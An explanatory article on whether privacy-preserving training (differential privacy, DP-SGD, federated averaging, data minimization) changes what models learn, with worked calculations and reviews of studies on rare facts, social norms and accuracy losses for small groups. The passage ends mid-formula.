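# Do privacy-preserving training methods change what values and behaviors models learn?

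## How differential privacy, federated learning and data minimization alter training

Differential privacy, federated learning and data minimization aim to protect the people whose data train a machine-learning model. Differential privacy (DP) sets a mathematical limit on how much adding or removing one unit of data, such as one record or everything one person wrote, can change the distribution of a training procedure's results. Federated learning keeps the data where they are held, such as on phones or in hospitals, and sends only changes to the model to a central server. Data minimization means collecting, keeping or training on no more personal data than a purpose needs.

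Models can memorize individual training examples and reproduce them later, and these methods are meant to reduce that risk. NIST, the US standards agency, cites experiments in which Carlini and colleagues extracted sensitive details such as social security numbers from trained language models, and found that training with differential privacy blocked the attack. But the same limit on the data's influence that keeps a model from storing one patient's address may also keep it from learning about a rare disease, a regional custom or an opinion that few people in the data hold.

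### Ordinary training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A loss function measures how badly the network's output matches a training example. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number per parameter, and it gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), draws a small random batch of examples, averages their gradients, moves the parameters a short step against the average, and repeats this many thousands of times.

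This procedure doesn't cap the size of any one example's gradient. An example that the model handles badly tends to produce a large gradient, so it changes the parameters more than other examples in the batch do. This is one way a network learns unusual cases.

### The definition of differential privacy

Take two data sets, D and D′, that differ only in that one of them contains one extra record. A randomized training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

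Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The numbers ε and δ are the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. Leaving δ aside, ε = 2 means that one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e², or about 7.4. Suppose the outcome is a model that completes a certain sentence with a certain name. If training without the record produces such a model 1% of the time, training with it can do so at most 7.4% of the time. At ε = 0 the result would not depend on the data. In *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide from Google, Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) count values up to 10 as reasonable for machine learning and reserve "strong" for values up to 1, although ε = 10 permits a ratio of about 22,000, which sounds like no protection. They defend this partly on the grounds that the usual calculations assume an attacker who sees every intermediate state of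 training, while in practice developers release only the final model.

The term δ is a small allowance for outcomes that violate the ratio bound. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend setting it well below one divided by the number of records, because in the worst case each record has a probability δ of being exposed.

*Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) also interprets the definition in terms of an attacker who tries to tell whether a record was in the training data. The definition limits how rare the attacker's false alarms and missed detections can both be. With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, an attacker with a 1% false alarm rate correctly detects a record's presence at most 7.4% of the time.

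A procedure that always gives the same result for the same data cannot meet the definition unless it ignores the data, so private training needs random noise. A model can still learn general patterns under DP. If thousands of people write that tea goes with milk, removing one person's data barely changes the model, so DP does not prevent it from learning the pattern. The guarantee also holds whatever is done to the model afterwards, as long as nobody uses the private data again.

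### One step of private training

The most common private training method is DP-SGD, which Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, adapted to deep networks. It changes ordinary SGD in two places. A single step runs as follows:

1. Draw a random batch, including each example independently with the same probability. Call the expected batch size L.
2. Compute the gradient of each example separately.
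3. Clip: if a gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C and keep its direction. Leave shorter gradients alone.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
6. Divide by L, and step against the result.

A two-parameter model illustrates the effect. Suppose C = 1, σ = 1 and L = 3, and the batch holds two ordinary examples and one unusual one.

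| Example | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 1 | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0) |
| Ordinary 2 | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) |
| Unusual | (−3, 4) | 5 | (−0.6, 0.8) |

Ordinary SGD would average the raw gradients to (−0.53, 1.33). The first coordinate is negative only because of the unusual example, since the other two gradients are positive there. After clipping, the sum is (0.8, 0.8) and the average is (0.27, 0.27), so the first coordinate now has the same sign as in the two ordinary examples. Random noise is then added to the clipped sum. If the noise is (−0.5, 0.9), the sum becomes (0.3, 1.7), and the step uses the average, (0.1, 0.57).

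In a batch this small, the noise is larger than the signal, with a standard deviation of 0.33 after division against a signal of 0.27. With 3,000 examples in the same proportions, the average gradient would still be 0.27 in each coordinate, but the noise would shrink to about 0.0003. Private training therefore works better with very large batches and data sets. Noise averages zero and partly cancels over many steps, but clipping always reduces the influence of the examples with the longest gradients, and a larger batch does not undo this.

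Each training step uses up some of the privacy budget. In the analysis by Abadi and colleagues, ε grows in proportion to the fraction of the data in each batch and to the square root of the number of steps, and it falls as σ rises. The reported ε also depends on how it is calculated. For 10,000 steps with 1% of the data in each, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, their method gives ε ≈ 1.26, while the best earlier general theorem gives 9.34 for the same training run because its bound is looser. A reported ε is thus an upper limit on the influence of a record, and the real influence may be far smaller.

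The clipping limit C does not affect ε, because the noise scales with C. Two developers can therefore train at the same ε with different values of C and end up with models that have learned different things.

### The unit of privacy and groups of records

Interpreting a value of ε requires knowing the unit of privacy, which may be one record, one text sequence, one preference label or all data from one user. For language models, the unit is often a sequence of fixed length, measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. For example, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) protect sequences of 512 tokens in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that the same ε offers substantially different protection for sequences of 32 and of 128 tokens, so sequence length, which engineers once chose for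 convenience, now determines what the privacy claim covers.

People also contribute unequal amounts of data. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of 2 training records per sender in the Enron email collection, a standard research data set, with an average of 13.2 and a maximum of 5,049. A privacy guarantee that applies to each record separately therefore gives the typical sender tolerable protection but the most prolific sender almost none.

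Under group privacy, the protection weakens as more records are considered together. If a procedure is (ε, δ)-private for one record, then for k records ε becomes kε and δ becomes δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) (Steinke and Steinke, 2025, *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics*). For a model trained at ε = 2, three records together have ε = 6 and a permitted ratio of about 400, and five have ε = 10 and a ratio of about 22,000. At the same starting ε, if δ for one record is one in a million, the formula gives a δ above 1 for eight records, which guarantees nothing. Chua and colleagues use tighter bounds specific to DP-SGD, but the protection still weakens as the group grows.

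This fading makes private learning possible because it allows a fact that recurs in many records to influence the model more than a fact in one record can. The formula only permits that influence, and whether a model learns something that occurs five or fifty times depends on the clipping, the noise and the rest of the data. Clipping and noise can also change a model when the formal guarantee is meaningless. Ponomareva and colleagues cite an experiment in which memorization fell markedly even with an ε as high as 10⁹.

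A developer can protect whole users directly by grouping the gradients by person. The algorithm draws a batch of users, averages the gradients of some records from each, and clips each user's average to a maximum length of C. A user who sent 5,049 emails can then influence a training step no more than a user who sent two.

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that private information has no clear boundary in text. One person's illness may come up in the messages of a dozen friends, and a community may share a secret. Leaving everything one person wrote out of the training data would not remove such information, so a privacy guarantee about one person's writing does not cover it.

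### Federated averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated learning with mobile phones in mind. Its algorithm, federated averaging, works in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the available devices and sends them the current model. Each device trains the model for a while on its own data and returns the updated parameters. The server averages these parameters, weighting each device by its number of examples, and the result is the starting model for the next round.

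If every device takes part and takes only one gradient step on all its data, the result equals one step of ordinary training on the pooled data, so federated learning doesn't change what the model learns. The results can differ when devices take many local steps between averages, because each copy of the model drifts toward its own user's habits. Devices join when they are charging and on an unmetered connection, and McMahan and colleagues observe that speakers of American and British English will tend to plug in their phones at different hours. The training schedule can therefore change whose language the model learns.

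Keeping data local does not by itself guarantee DP, because the update that leaves the phone can reveal private information. In a simple model that represents text by which words occur in it, the nonzero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. Encryption or secure aggregation can hide individual updates from the server, but the finished model may still have memorized some of the data, and anyone who can query the model may be able to extract it. Limiting that risk requires clipping and noise. In the private variant, DP-FedAvg, the server clips each user's whole update to length C, adds noise to the sum and divides by the number of users, which gives a user-level guarantee. Google used a related approach for Gboard's Spanish next-word prediction model, with ε = 8.9 for all the data on one device.

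In the version Ponomareva and colleagues describe, DP-FedAvg also changes how the average is weighted. Suppose one phone holds 900 messages and another holds 100. Plain federated averaging gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, while DP-FedAvg weights them equally. A developer who switches to DP-FedAvg to add privacy therefore also changes how much each phone's data counts, perhaps without meaning to.

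### Data minimization

McMahan and colleagues present federated learning as an application of data minimization, since the server receives only what it needs to improve the model. Data minimization also includes three kinds of simpler measures applied to the data before training.

A developer can train on fewer records, as Chua and colleagues did by capping the number of emails per sender. Lowering the cap made the model's predictions worse even without DP, and adding DP at the higher cap made them worse by a larger amount. They measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Without DP, a small GPT-2 model scored 19.53 with up to ten emails per sender and 23.00 with up to two. With up to ten emails and user-level DP at ε = 8, it scored 28.51.

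A developer can also keep fewer fields, for instance by deleting names, postal codes or ethnicity from a table of patients. The remaining fields may still carry much of the same information, so the model can still use it indirectly. Deleting a field such as ethnicity also removes the column an auditor would need to compare the model's errors between groups.

Finally, a developer can keep the records but replace personal details, such as names or addresses, with blanks or generic labels. A person or program must then decide which words are private, whereas DP avoids that decision by treating every unit alike.

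None of these measures gives a DP guarantee. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal describe how attackers have used outside information to link records without names back to individuals. The measures also affect learning differently from DP, because a model trained with DP can still learn a fact that is repeated often, whereas deleting every mention of a field removes it from training however often it appeared in the original data.

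### What "values and behaviors" can mean in a measurement

Experiments can test a model's values only as the answers, associations and opinions it favors. For a classifier, researchers compare results across groups. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, distinguish statistical parity, which compares how often each group receives a positive decision, from equal opportunity, which compares how often the model recognizes the actual positives in each group. For a language model, researchers may compare the probabilities of two sentences that differ only in the group they mention, compare the model's answers to survey questions with a population's, or check its statements against a reference text. They can also measure calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

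A result on one of these does not carry over to another, and general quality does not reliably measure any of them. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on encyclopedia articles, the private version often had better perplexity on a topic, but the ordinary version wrote more accurate articles on average. Perplexity alone would not have revealed the loss of accuracy.

### Rival explanations for a difference

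When a privately trained model behaves differently from an ordinary one, at least four causes are possible, and they call for different remedies.

One possible cause is that private training weakens the effect of rare data. Clipping limits the influence of unusual examples, and noise hides signals that only a few records carry. Near, Darais and colleagues warn in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* that noise affects small groups more, which is one reason to expect unequal losses of accuracy. If this is the cause, the damage should shrink when researchers add more copies or more examples of the same thing and hold everything else fixed.

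Another explanation is that the private model is simply weaker. Ponomareva and colleagues report that the best private image classifier trained on ImageNet without extra data reached 32.4% accuracy at ε = 8, against 76.8% for the same network with ordinary training. A model that much weaker will make more errors of almost every kind, and because rare cases are often also hard, its general weakness can look like a specific failure to learn rare data. The remedy is to compare it with an ordinary model of similar general ability. Ramesh and colleagues compare VaultGemma, a language model trained privately from the start, with its nonprivate counterpart and with the older GPT-2 XL, which performs about as well on standard benchmarks. Such matches are imperfect. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, so a difference in factual knowledge may come from the age of its training data.

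Poor tuning is another possible explanation. Private training needs its own settings, especially a clipping limit C and a learning rate chosen together, and much larger batches. Researchers who reuse the settings of an ordinary model may be measuring the effect of their choice of C. Data set size also matters, because with enough data and computation the accuracy gap at a given ε can become small. A large loss on a few thousand records is weak evidence about what the same ε would do to a model trained on billions.

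The last candidate is the rule for combining groups. Designers of federated systems must choose whether to weight by records, by people or by communities, and even without added noise, a majority can prevail under one rule and not under another. To separate this effect from that of privacy, an experiment has to vary the weights and the privacy budget one at a time.

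## Facts and norms that appear only a few times in the training data

Clipping and noise limit how much a model can learn from any small group of records. This limit hurts performance more when the model would otherwise gain more from rare examples. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that this gain is large and that a model cannot reach the best achievable accuracy without memorizing rare examples.

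### Feldman's argument

Feldman considers a classifier, such as one that labels photographs, and treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations. The class "bird" contains numerous species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. The argument runs as follows:

1. The frequencies of subpopulations have a long tail. A few are common, and a great many are rare but together account for a large share of the cases a model will meet.
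2. In a data set of n examples, many subpopulations therefore appear exactly once.
3. The learner cannot infer the label of such a case from the rest of the data, but one labeled example lets it classify other cases of the same kind.
4. A single example does not reveal whether its subpopulation has a frequency near 1/n, and so is likely to turn up again, or is so rare that it never will. A learner that wants to catch the merely uncommon cases has to memorize the freak ones too.
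5. DP limits how far one example can change the model, and so it limits memorization.

Memorization here means the probability that a model gives an example's label when the example is in its training data, minus that probability when it is not. If a model labels a photograph of a rare bird correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 10% of the time otherwise, its memorization score for that photograph is 0.85.

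To put a price on forgetting, Feldman proves that

excess error ≥ τ₁ × (number of once-only examples the model gets wrong),

where τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] and α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. In words, τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once in the data. Feldman works this out for 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations under Zipf's law, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are then the only one of their kind, and each one the model gets wrong adds about 0.47/50,000 to its error. With ten classes, a model that merely guesses on these examples gets about 7,650 wrong, which adds roughly 7 percentage points to an unavoidable error of about 15%.

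For an example that appears once and is equally likely to have any of ten labels, a private model gives the right label with probability at most e^ε/10 + δ. At ε = 1 this is about 27%. Above ε = 2.3 the bound exceeds 1 and sets no limit. The bound is tighter when the answer is harder to guess. With 50,000 equally likely answers, it is about 6% at ε = 8. But if the record appears twice, group privacy doubles ε to 16, and the bound exceeds 1 again. At the values of ε that developers commonly use, the definition of DP therefore restricts the memorization of single records much more than that of facts with a few copies.

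The same model explains why limiting memorization can raise error more for one group than for another. Feldman compares two groups that each have ten classes and 5,000 subpopulations and differ only in their number of examples, 50,000 in one and 10,000 in the other. Capping the memorization score at 0.5, which corresponds to ε of about 1.8, adds 1.5 points of error for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller. Error also rises about twice as much for a group with the same number of examples but five times as many subpopulations, so a large group with varied customs or symptoms can be at a disadvantage too.

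### Whether natural data fit the argument

The long tail is well documented. Feldman points to SUN, a collection of annotated scenes in which the number of examples per object class is long-tailed, as is the number per type of view within a class. For text, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes web-scale training data as following steep power laws, with most knowledge appearing infrequently.

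But Feldman also proves that if no subpopulations have frequencies near 1/n, ignoring examples that appear only once barely reduces accuracy, however many there are. Text contains many strings that appear once and will never help answer anyone else's question, such as a booking reference or a private phone number, so a model loses little by forgetting them. A dosing rule for a rare disease may also appear only once, but other patients will need it. How much private training reduces accuracy depends on the mix of these two kinds of material, which probably differs between, say, a collection of emails and an encyclopedia.

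Direct tests on images support the theory. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated which training examples image classifiers had memorized. Some were mislabeled or bizarre, and others were correctly labeled but unusual. Removing the memorized examples from training significantly lowered accuracy. They also found many pairs of similar, atypical images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where removing the training image sharply reduced accuracy on the test image but had no significant effect on other images. The theory predicts this if one example teaches the model about a whole subpopulation.

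*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) later provided the first systematic check of the theory on language tasks. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis review the field in *SoK: Memorisation in Machine Learning* and conclude that in both common image and common text data sets, a substantial proportion of training examples have an outsized effect on a few specific test examples.

For language models, the most doubtful step in Feldman's argument is the claim that the learner cannot infer a rare case from the others. In his calculations, the labels of different subpopulations can be unrelated. Real knowledge is often more regular. For example, a model that has learned general grammar can inflect a word that appeared only once in its training data. The more a model can rely on general knowledge, the less it needs to memorize and the less differential privacy reduces its accuracy. But it still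 has to memorize arbitrary facts, such as the name of a village's founder.

However, memorizing rare items can also help a model with cases that don't resemble them. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) proves that a linear model can learn features that appeared once in training and handle combinations of them that never appeared. In the paper's experiments, neural networks had to add up the values of three images, some of them from symbol classes that appeared only once. Networks that processed each image separately could handle new combinations of these symbols if they had memorized the training data. They did much worse with strong weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that discourages memorization. None of this work used DP, but it suggests that a private model that fails to learn a rare fact may also fail on questions whose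 answers depend only partly on that fact.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that research on memorization tends to group valid rare examples with errors, and that privacy methods that suppress the errors also discard the valid examples. This is hard to avoid because valid rare examples and errors can look identical in the training data (Feldman's fourth step). To treat them differently, a developer would need outside information, such as knowing that certain records come from a reliable source.

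### How many examples outweigh the noise

Feldman's results cover any private algorithm. For DP-SGD in particular, a short calculation gives a rough idea of how many examples a fact needs.

Suppose k records contain the same fact. Whenever the algorithm samples one of them, that record's gradient pushes the model in the same direction with the full clipped length C. The sampling rate q is the probability that a given record is in the batch at a given step.

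- A step includes kq of these records on average, so the expected push is kqC.
- Over T steps, the pushes add up to TkqC.
- The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of σC at each step. Independent noise partly cancels, so after T steps its standard deviation is √T·σC.

Dividing the push by the noise gives a signal-to-noise ratio of

√T · k · q / σ.

The clipping limit cancels out of the signal-to-noise ratio. With 1,000 training steps (T), a sampling rate (q) of 0.01 and a noise multiplier (σ) of 1, the ratio for k records is about 0.32k. The signal from one record is about a third the size of the noise, which makes it practically undetectable. Ten records raise the ratio to 3.2, and a hundred raise it to 32.

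This calculation is close to a best case because it assumes plain SGD with a constant learning rate, and gradients that never change direction or fall below the clipping limit. In practice, two wordings of the same fact produce different gradients, the gradients shrink as the model learns the fact, and gradients from other records may point the opposite way. The calculation also includes noise in only one direction, but noise in the other directions can damage the rest of the model and so its ability to use the fact. The model is therefore unlikely to learn the fact if the ratio is below 1, and may fail to learn it even if the ratio is well above 1.

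Collecting more data is the usual remedy for the losses of private training, but it does not help the model learn a fact that still appears in the same number of records, k. The ratio of the fact's signal to the added noise is proportional to k times √T·q/σ, and in the analysis by Abadi and colleagues, ε depends on that same factor, √T·q/σ. A developer who keeps ε fixed therefore keeps the factor roughly fixed, and only a larger k can raise the ratio. For example, if a data set grows from 100,000 records to 10 million and the developer enlarges the batch from 1,000 to 100,000, q stays at 0.01, and at the same ε the ratio stays roughly the same unless k grows.

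| | Ratio with 100,000 records | Ratio with 10 million records |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that 1 in 1,000 records contains | 32 (k = 100) | 3,200 (k = 10,000) |
| A rule that 5 records contain | 1.6 (k = 5) | 1.6 (k = 5) |

If the developer instead leaves the batch at 1,000, q falls to 0.0001 and the ratio for the five records drops to 0.016. Privacy becomes stronger, so the developer could train for more steps or add less noise and still match the original privacy level, but this would only bring the ratio back to about where it started.

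### Invented facts taught to GPT-2

Ramesh and colleagues directly varied how often facts appeared in the training data. They made up 30 facts about fictional places, such as "the capital of [place] is [name]", so that no model could know them beforehand. The facts were split into six tiers of five, and each fact appeared 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 or 60 times per epoch (one pass through the data), depending on its tier. The researchers trained both a pretrained GPT-2 and one with random starting parameters for 15 epochs, so the rarest facts appeared about 15 times in total and the most frequent about 900 times. They raised σ from 0 to 1, which lowered ε from infinity to about 6. A tier counted as learned if the model gave the correct answers an average probability of at least 0.5.

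Without noise, the pretrained model learned even the facts that appeared once per epoch. At ε = 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times, and at ε = 13 and ε = 6 it learned none.

For ε = 1311, which offers practically no formal protection, the paper gives the pretrained model's threshold as 30 copies per epoch in one sentence and as 7 in another, where 30 is the threshold for the randomly initialized model. The lower figure is probably right, because the main text describes a stark gap between the two models and, according to the caption of the detailed plots in the appendix, pretrained models learn at lower frequencies. With either threshold, noise too weak to give a meaningful guarantee was enough to stop the model from learning the rarest facts.

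Between no noise and ε = 30, more copies of a fact made up for more noise, which suggests that the obstacle was rarity rather than general weakness. The complete failure at ε = 13 and below is harder to interpret. All the tiers together make only 580 records per epoch, so a fact with 60 copies was about a tenth of the training data and hardly rare. The definition of DP didn't rule out learning it either, because with 30 possible answers, the bound e^ε/30 is above 1 even for a single copy at ε = 6.

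The failure must therefore come from how DP-SGD behaves on such a small data set. With batches of 64, the sampling rate was about 0.11 and training took about 136 steps. At ε = 13, where σ = 0.7, the formula above gives a fact with 60 copies a ratio of about 110, yet the model did not learn it. A likely reason is the noise in the other directions. In a model with 100 million trainable parameters, the total noise is about 10,000 times as large as its component in any one direction, or about 90 times as large as the push from those 60 copies. This comparison is rough because the researchers used AdamW, which rescales each parameter's updates, but it suggests that the noise overwhelmed everything the model was learning, not just the rarest facts. Larger batches, which private training normally needs, would have reduced the noise relative to the pattern that all the sentences share.

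The numbers are also uncertain. With five facts per tier, one or two facts can move a threshold to the next tier, and the researchers tested only a clipping limit of 1. The experiment is good evidence that private training raises the number of repetitions a fact needs, and that pretraining lowers it. But a developer with a billion records can't use it to determine whether 7, 60 or 600 copies will be enough.

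### Theories of how private networks learn features

Ding, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective*, mathematically analyze how a two-layer network learns when only its first layer is trained. Each input has a feature that indicates the class, such as the wheel of a car, and a background unrelated to the class. They show that private training needs a stronger feature, relative to the background, than ordinary training does. One condition for learning the feature is that this relative strength times nε exceeds a threshold. More data can therefore make up for more privacy, but in this model every example of a class contains the same feature. They also show that when ordinary training leads the network to memorize backgrounds instead of learning the feature, private training does too over a range of ε.

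Their analysis leaves out clipping and rare cases. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes both. In the paper's model, the second part of each input varies from example to example in a way that depends on the class. A network can therefore classify an input either by the feature its class shares or by having memorized similar variations. The paper defines long-tailed inputs as those whose variations an ordinarily trained network matches especially strongly. Clipping shrinks each step toward memorizing the variations, and noise disrupts the memorization that remains. As noise increases, the upper bound on error rises faster for long-tailed inputs than for inputs overall.

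Their analysis also bears on whether larger data sets help. When they substitute the amount of noise that a given ε requires, the total number of records cancels out of the bound on a class's error. The bound then falls as that class gains records and rises as the other classes grow. This agrees with the calculation for a fixed k and suggests that adding data about everyone else could make matters slightly worse.

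These comparisons are between upper bounds, however, and a higher upper bound on the error doesn't prove that the error is higher. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard image collections, ordinary networks were about equally accurate on typical and atypical test images, while private networks at ε = 8 were clearly less accurate on the atypical ones. On synthetic data, private networks came close to the best possible accuracy when the shared feature was strong, but did badly when it was weak and they had to rely on memorized variations. The researchers did not compare the private networks with ordinary ones of similar overall accuracy, so some of the difference on atypical images may come from the private networks being less accurate in general.

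### From facts to norms

These works use evidence from image labels, digits and invented facts. None tests social norms, so any conclusions here about norms are inferences.

Suppose that in a data set of 10 million records, 10,000 mention that mourners wear black, and 12 describe a district where they wear white. With the settings used above, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 3,200 for the common norm and at most 3.8 for the local one. The model will almost certainly learn the common norm but may not learn the local one. If it doesn't, it would probably still answer a question about the district. In Feldman's model, the best guess about a case the learner has not memorized is whatever the rest of the data make most likely, which here is black. A private model could therefore present the majority's custom as universal.

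Norms differ from invented facts in ways that could make them easier or harder to learn with private training. People follow norms far more often than they state them, so a story in which guests arrive in white counts as a further example, and k may be much larger than the number of explicit statements. But these examples vary more than copies of one sentence, and their gradients are less well aligned. The majority's norm can also contradict the local one, whereas nothing in the experiment by Ramesh and colleagues contradicted the invented capitals. Some norms follow from principles that are common in the data, so a model may be able to infer them without memorizing any record of them.

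The unit of privacy also matters. If one village elder wrote 300 records about a local custom and nobody else mentioned it, k would be 300 under record-level DP and the ratio could reach 95. Under user-level DP with the same sampling rate, the elder would count once and the ratio would be 0.32. If twelve villagers had each mentioned the custom once, the ratio would be 3.8 under both. The algorithm cannot distinguish a norm that only one person records from that person's private habits, which the guarantee is meant to hide.

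Feldman suggests giving smaller groups a weaker privacy guarantee in return for better accuracy. This would expose members of small communities to more risk, and they may already be easier to identify. A developer could also train the model without DP on published descriptions of a norm before private training begins. Ding and colleagues cite several studies in which features learned from public data improved private models, and the advantage of the pretrained GPT-2 is consistent with those results. This helps only with published norms, which leaves out many oral traditions and the unwritten rules of small groups.

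## Image and hospital classifiers: which groups lose accuracy

If private training weakens what a model learns from rare examples, it should reduce accuracy more for people who are rare in the data than for everyone else. Researchers call this the disparate impact of privacy. Experiments from 2019 and 2020 found a large disparate impact in image classifiers. Later experiments with pretrained models and better settings found a much smaller one, except when a group was very small or the pretraining images differed greatly from the private ones.

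### The experiments of 2019

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained models with and without DP-SGD on data in which some groups were much smaller than others. They aimed for ε below 10.

| Task | Large group | Small group | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, from photographs of faces | 29,500 lighter-skinned faces | 500 darker-skinned faces | below 10 (target) |
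| Sentiment of tweets | 60,000 in Standard American English | 1,000 in African-American English | 3.87 and 8.99 |
| Type of organism, from nature photographs | 20,574 birds | 1,119 ray-finned fishes | 4.67 |
| Handwritten digits | about 6,000 of most digits | 500 eights | 6.23 |

In all four tasks, small groups lost more accuracy than large ones under private training, but some of the experiments provide stronger evidence than others.

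In the gender task, accuracy fell more for darker-skinned faces than for lighter-skinned ones. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De et al., 2023) later reported a gap of about 12 percentage points on the face data. The test set had the same proportions as the training set, so it held only about 83 darker-skinned faces, and each one changed the group's accuracy by 1.2 points. The darker-skinned faces also came from a different photo collection, so both skin tone and the unfamiliar kind of photograph may have lowered the model's accuracy. A related test avoided this problem by using 60,000 faces from one collection, which were divided into 72 groups by age, gender and skin color. A private model trained to estimate age tended to be less accurate on the smaller groups, and the groups with the lowest accuracy under ordinary training lost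 the most accuracy.

The tweet experiment is limited evidence about whether private models understand dialect. The private model could not match the ordinary one after two days of training, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov made the task easier by adding a special emoji to 90% of the tweets. The emoji depended on the tweet's sentiment and dialect, so it revealed the answer. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect for Standard American English but dropped sharply for African-American English. This shows that the private model failed to learn two emoji that each appeared in about 450 tweets, but not that it failed to understand the dialect.

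On the nature photographs, the private model was almost as accurate as the ordinary one for large classes and much less accurate for small ones. Reptiles were an exception, because the private model classified them well even though they were relatively rare. Thirty epochs of private training took about four days, so the researchers completed only one full run. It used batches of 32 images, far smaller than private training normally needs.

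They also trained a next-word predictor on the posts of 80,000 Reddit users with DP-FedAvg, the private form of federated averaging, although at a larger ε. The private and ordinary models had almost the same overall accuracy, just over 18%, so a general loss of accuracy cannot explain the differences between them. The private model used a smaller vocabulary. It did worse for users who wrote with 500 to 1,000 different words, about equally well for users with larger vocabularies, and much better for those with very small ones. Common words account for most correct predictions, so the model's smaller vocabulary barely affected its overall accuracy.

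The digit experiment is the most informative because it separates the effects of clipping and noise. The researchers cut the number of eights in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, from 5,851 to 500 and compared the eights with the twos, which the model rarely confuses with eights.

| Training | Accuracy on eights |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% |
| Clipping only | 93% |
| Noise only | 93% |
| Clipping and noise (ε = 6.23) | 77% |

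Accuracy on twos fell only from 99% to 98% under full DP-SGD. Clipping alone and noise alone each lowered accuracy on eights by 4 points, but together they lowered it by 20. The researchers suspect that without clipping, the gradients of the eights stay large enough to outweigh the noise. Training for longer did not close the gap, and with only 50 eights to train on, the model couldn't learn the class at any ε below 10.

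### Census data and the role of group size

*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (Xu, Du and Wu, 2020) repeated the digit experiment and added two census data sets, Adult and Dutch, on which a simple model predicts a person's income category.

| Data set and ε | Group | Records | Accuracy without DP | Change with DP (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
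| Digits, 6.55 | Twos | 5,958 | 99.0% | −7.1 |
| | Eights | 500 | 92.9% | −68.1 |
| Adult, 3.1 | Men | 30,527 | 76.1% | −7.4 |
| | Women | 14,695 | 91.2% | −2.8 |
| Dutch, 2.66 | Men | 30,273 | 80.1% | −15.3 |
| | Women | 30,147 | 77.4% | −4.7 |
| Dutch with fewer women, 3.29 | Men | 30,000 | 83.4% | −8.6 |
| | Women | 10,000 | 70.6% | −24.0 |

On the Adult dataset, men lost more accuracy than women even though they were the majority. On the Dutch dataset, where the groups were the same size, men again lost more, even though the ordinary model was less accurate for women. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's proposed rule that the poor get poorer therefore doesn't hold in general. But group size does affect how much accuracy each group loses. When Xu and colleagues removed two-thirds of the women from the Dutch data, the pattern reversed and women lost almost three times as much as men.

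The 68-point loss on eights is more than three times the loss in the original experiment, although both experiments used the same clipping limit, noise, batch size and number of epochs. One difference was the learning rate, 0.05 in the original and 0.01 in the repeat. A low learning rate further shortens steps that clipping has already shortened, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov noted that changing the learning rate has the same effect as changing the clipping limit C. When Xu and colleagues raised C from 1 to 5, which does not change ε, the loss fell to 11.0 points on eights and 1.5 on twos. Most of the 68 points came from a poor choice of settings rather than the privacy guarantee. Even with the better setting, though, the rare class lost about seven times as much accuracy as the common one.

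### How clipping and noise produce unequal losses

For the eights, the harm builds up as follows:

1. A batch of 256 images contains two or three eights and about 28 of each common digit.
2. The model learns the common digits sooner. It still gets many eights wrong, so their gradients stay long.
3. In the experiment by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, the average gradient of the eights had a length of about 110 late in training, against 11 for the common digits. After clipping to C = 1, an example with a gradient of length 110 keeps less than 1% of it, while an example with a gradient of length 11 keeps 9%.
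4. The few clipped gradients of the eights do not stand out from the noise.
5. The model improves little on eights, so at the next step their gradients are long again.

Xu and colleagues put this in a formula for a single step. To simplify the mathematics, they used Laplace noise, which has a different shape from the Gaussian noise of DP-SGD. If a batch contains b examples from a group, with gradients of lengths |g₁|, …, |g_b|, the expected error in the private estimate of the group's average gradient is at most

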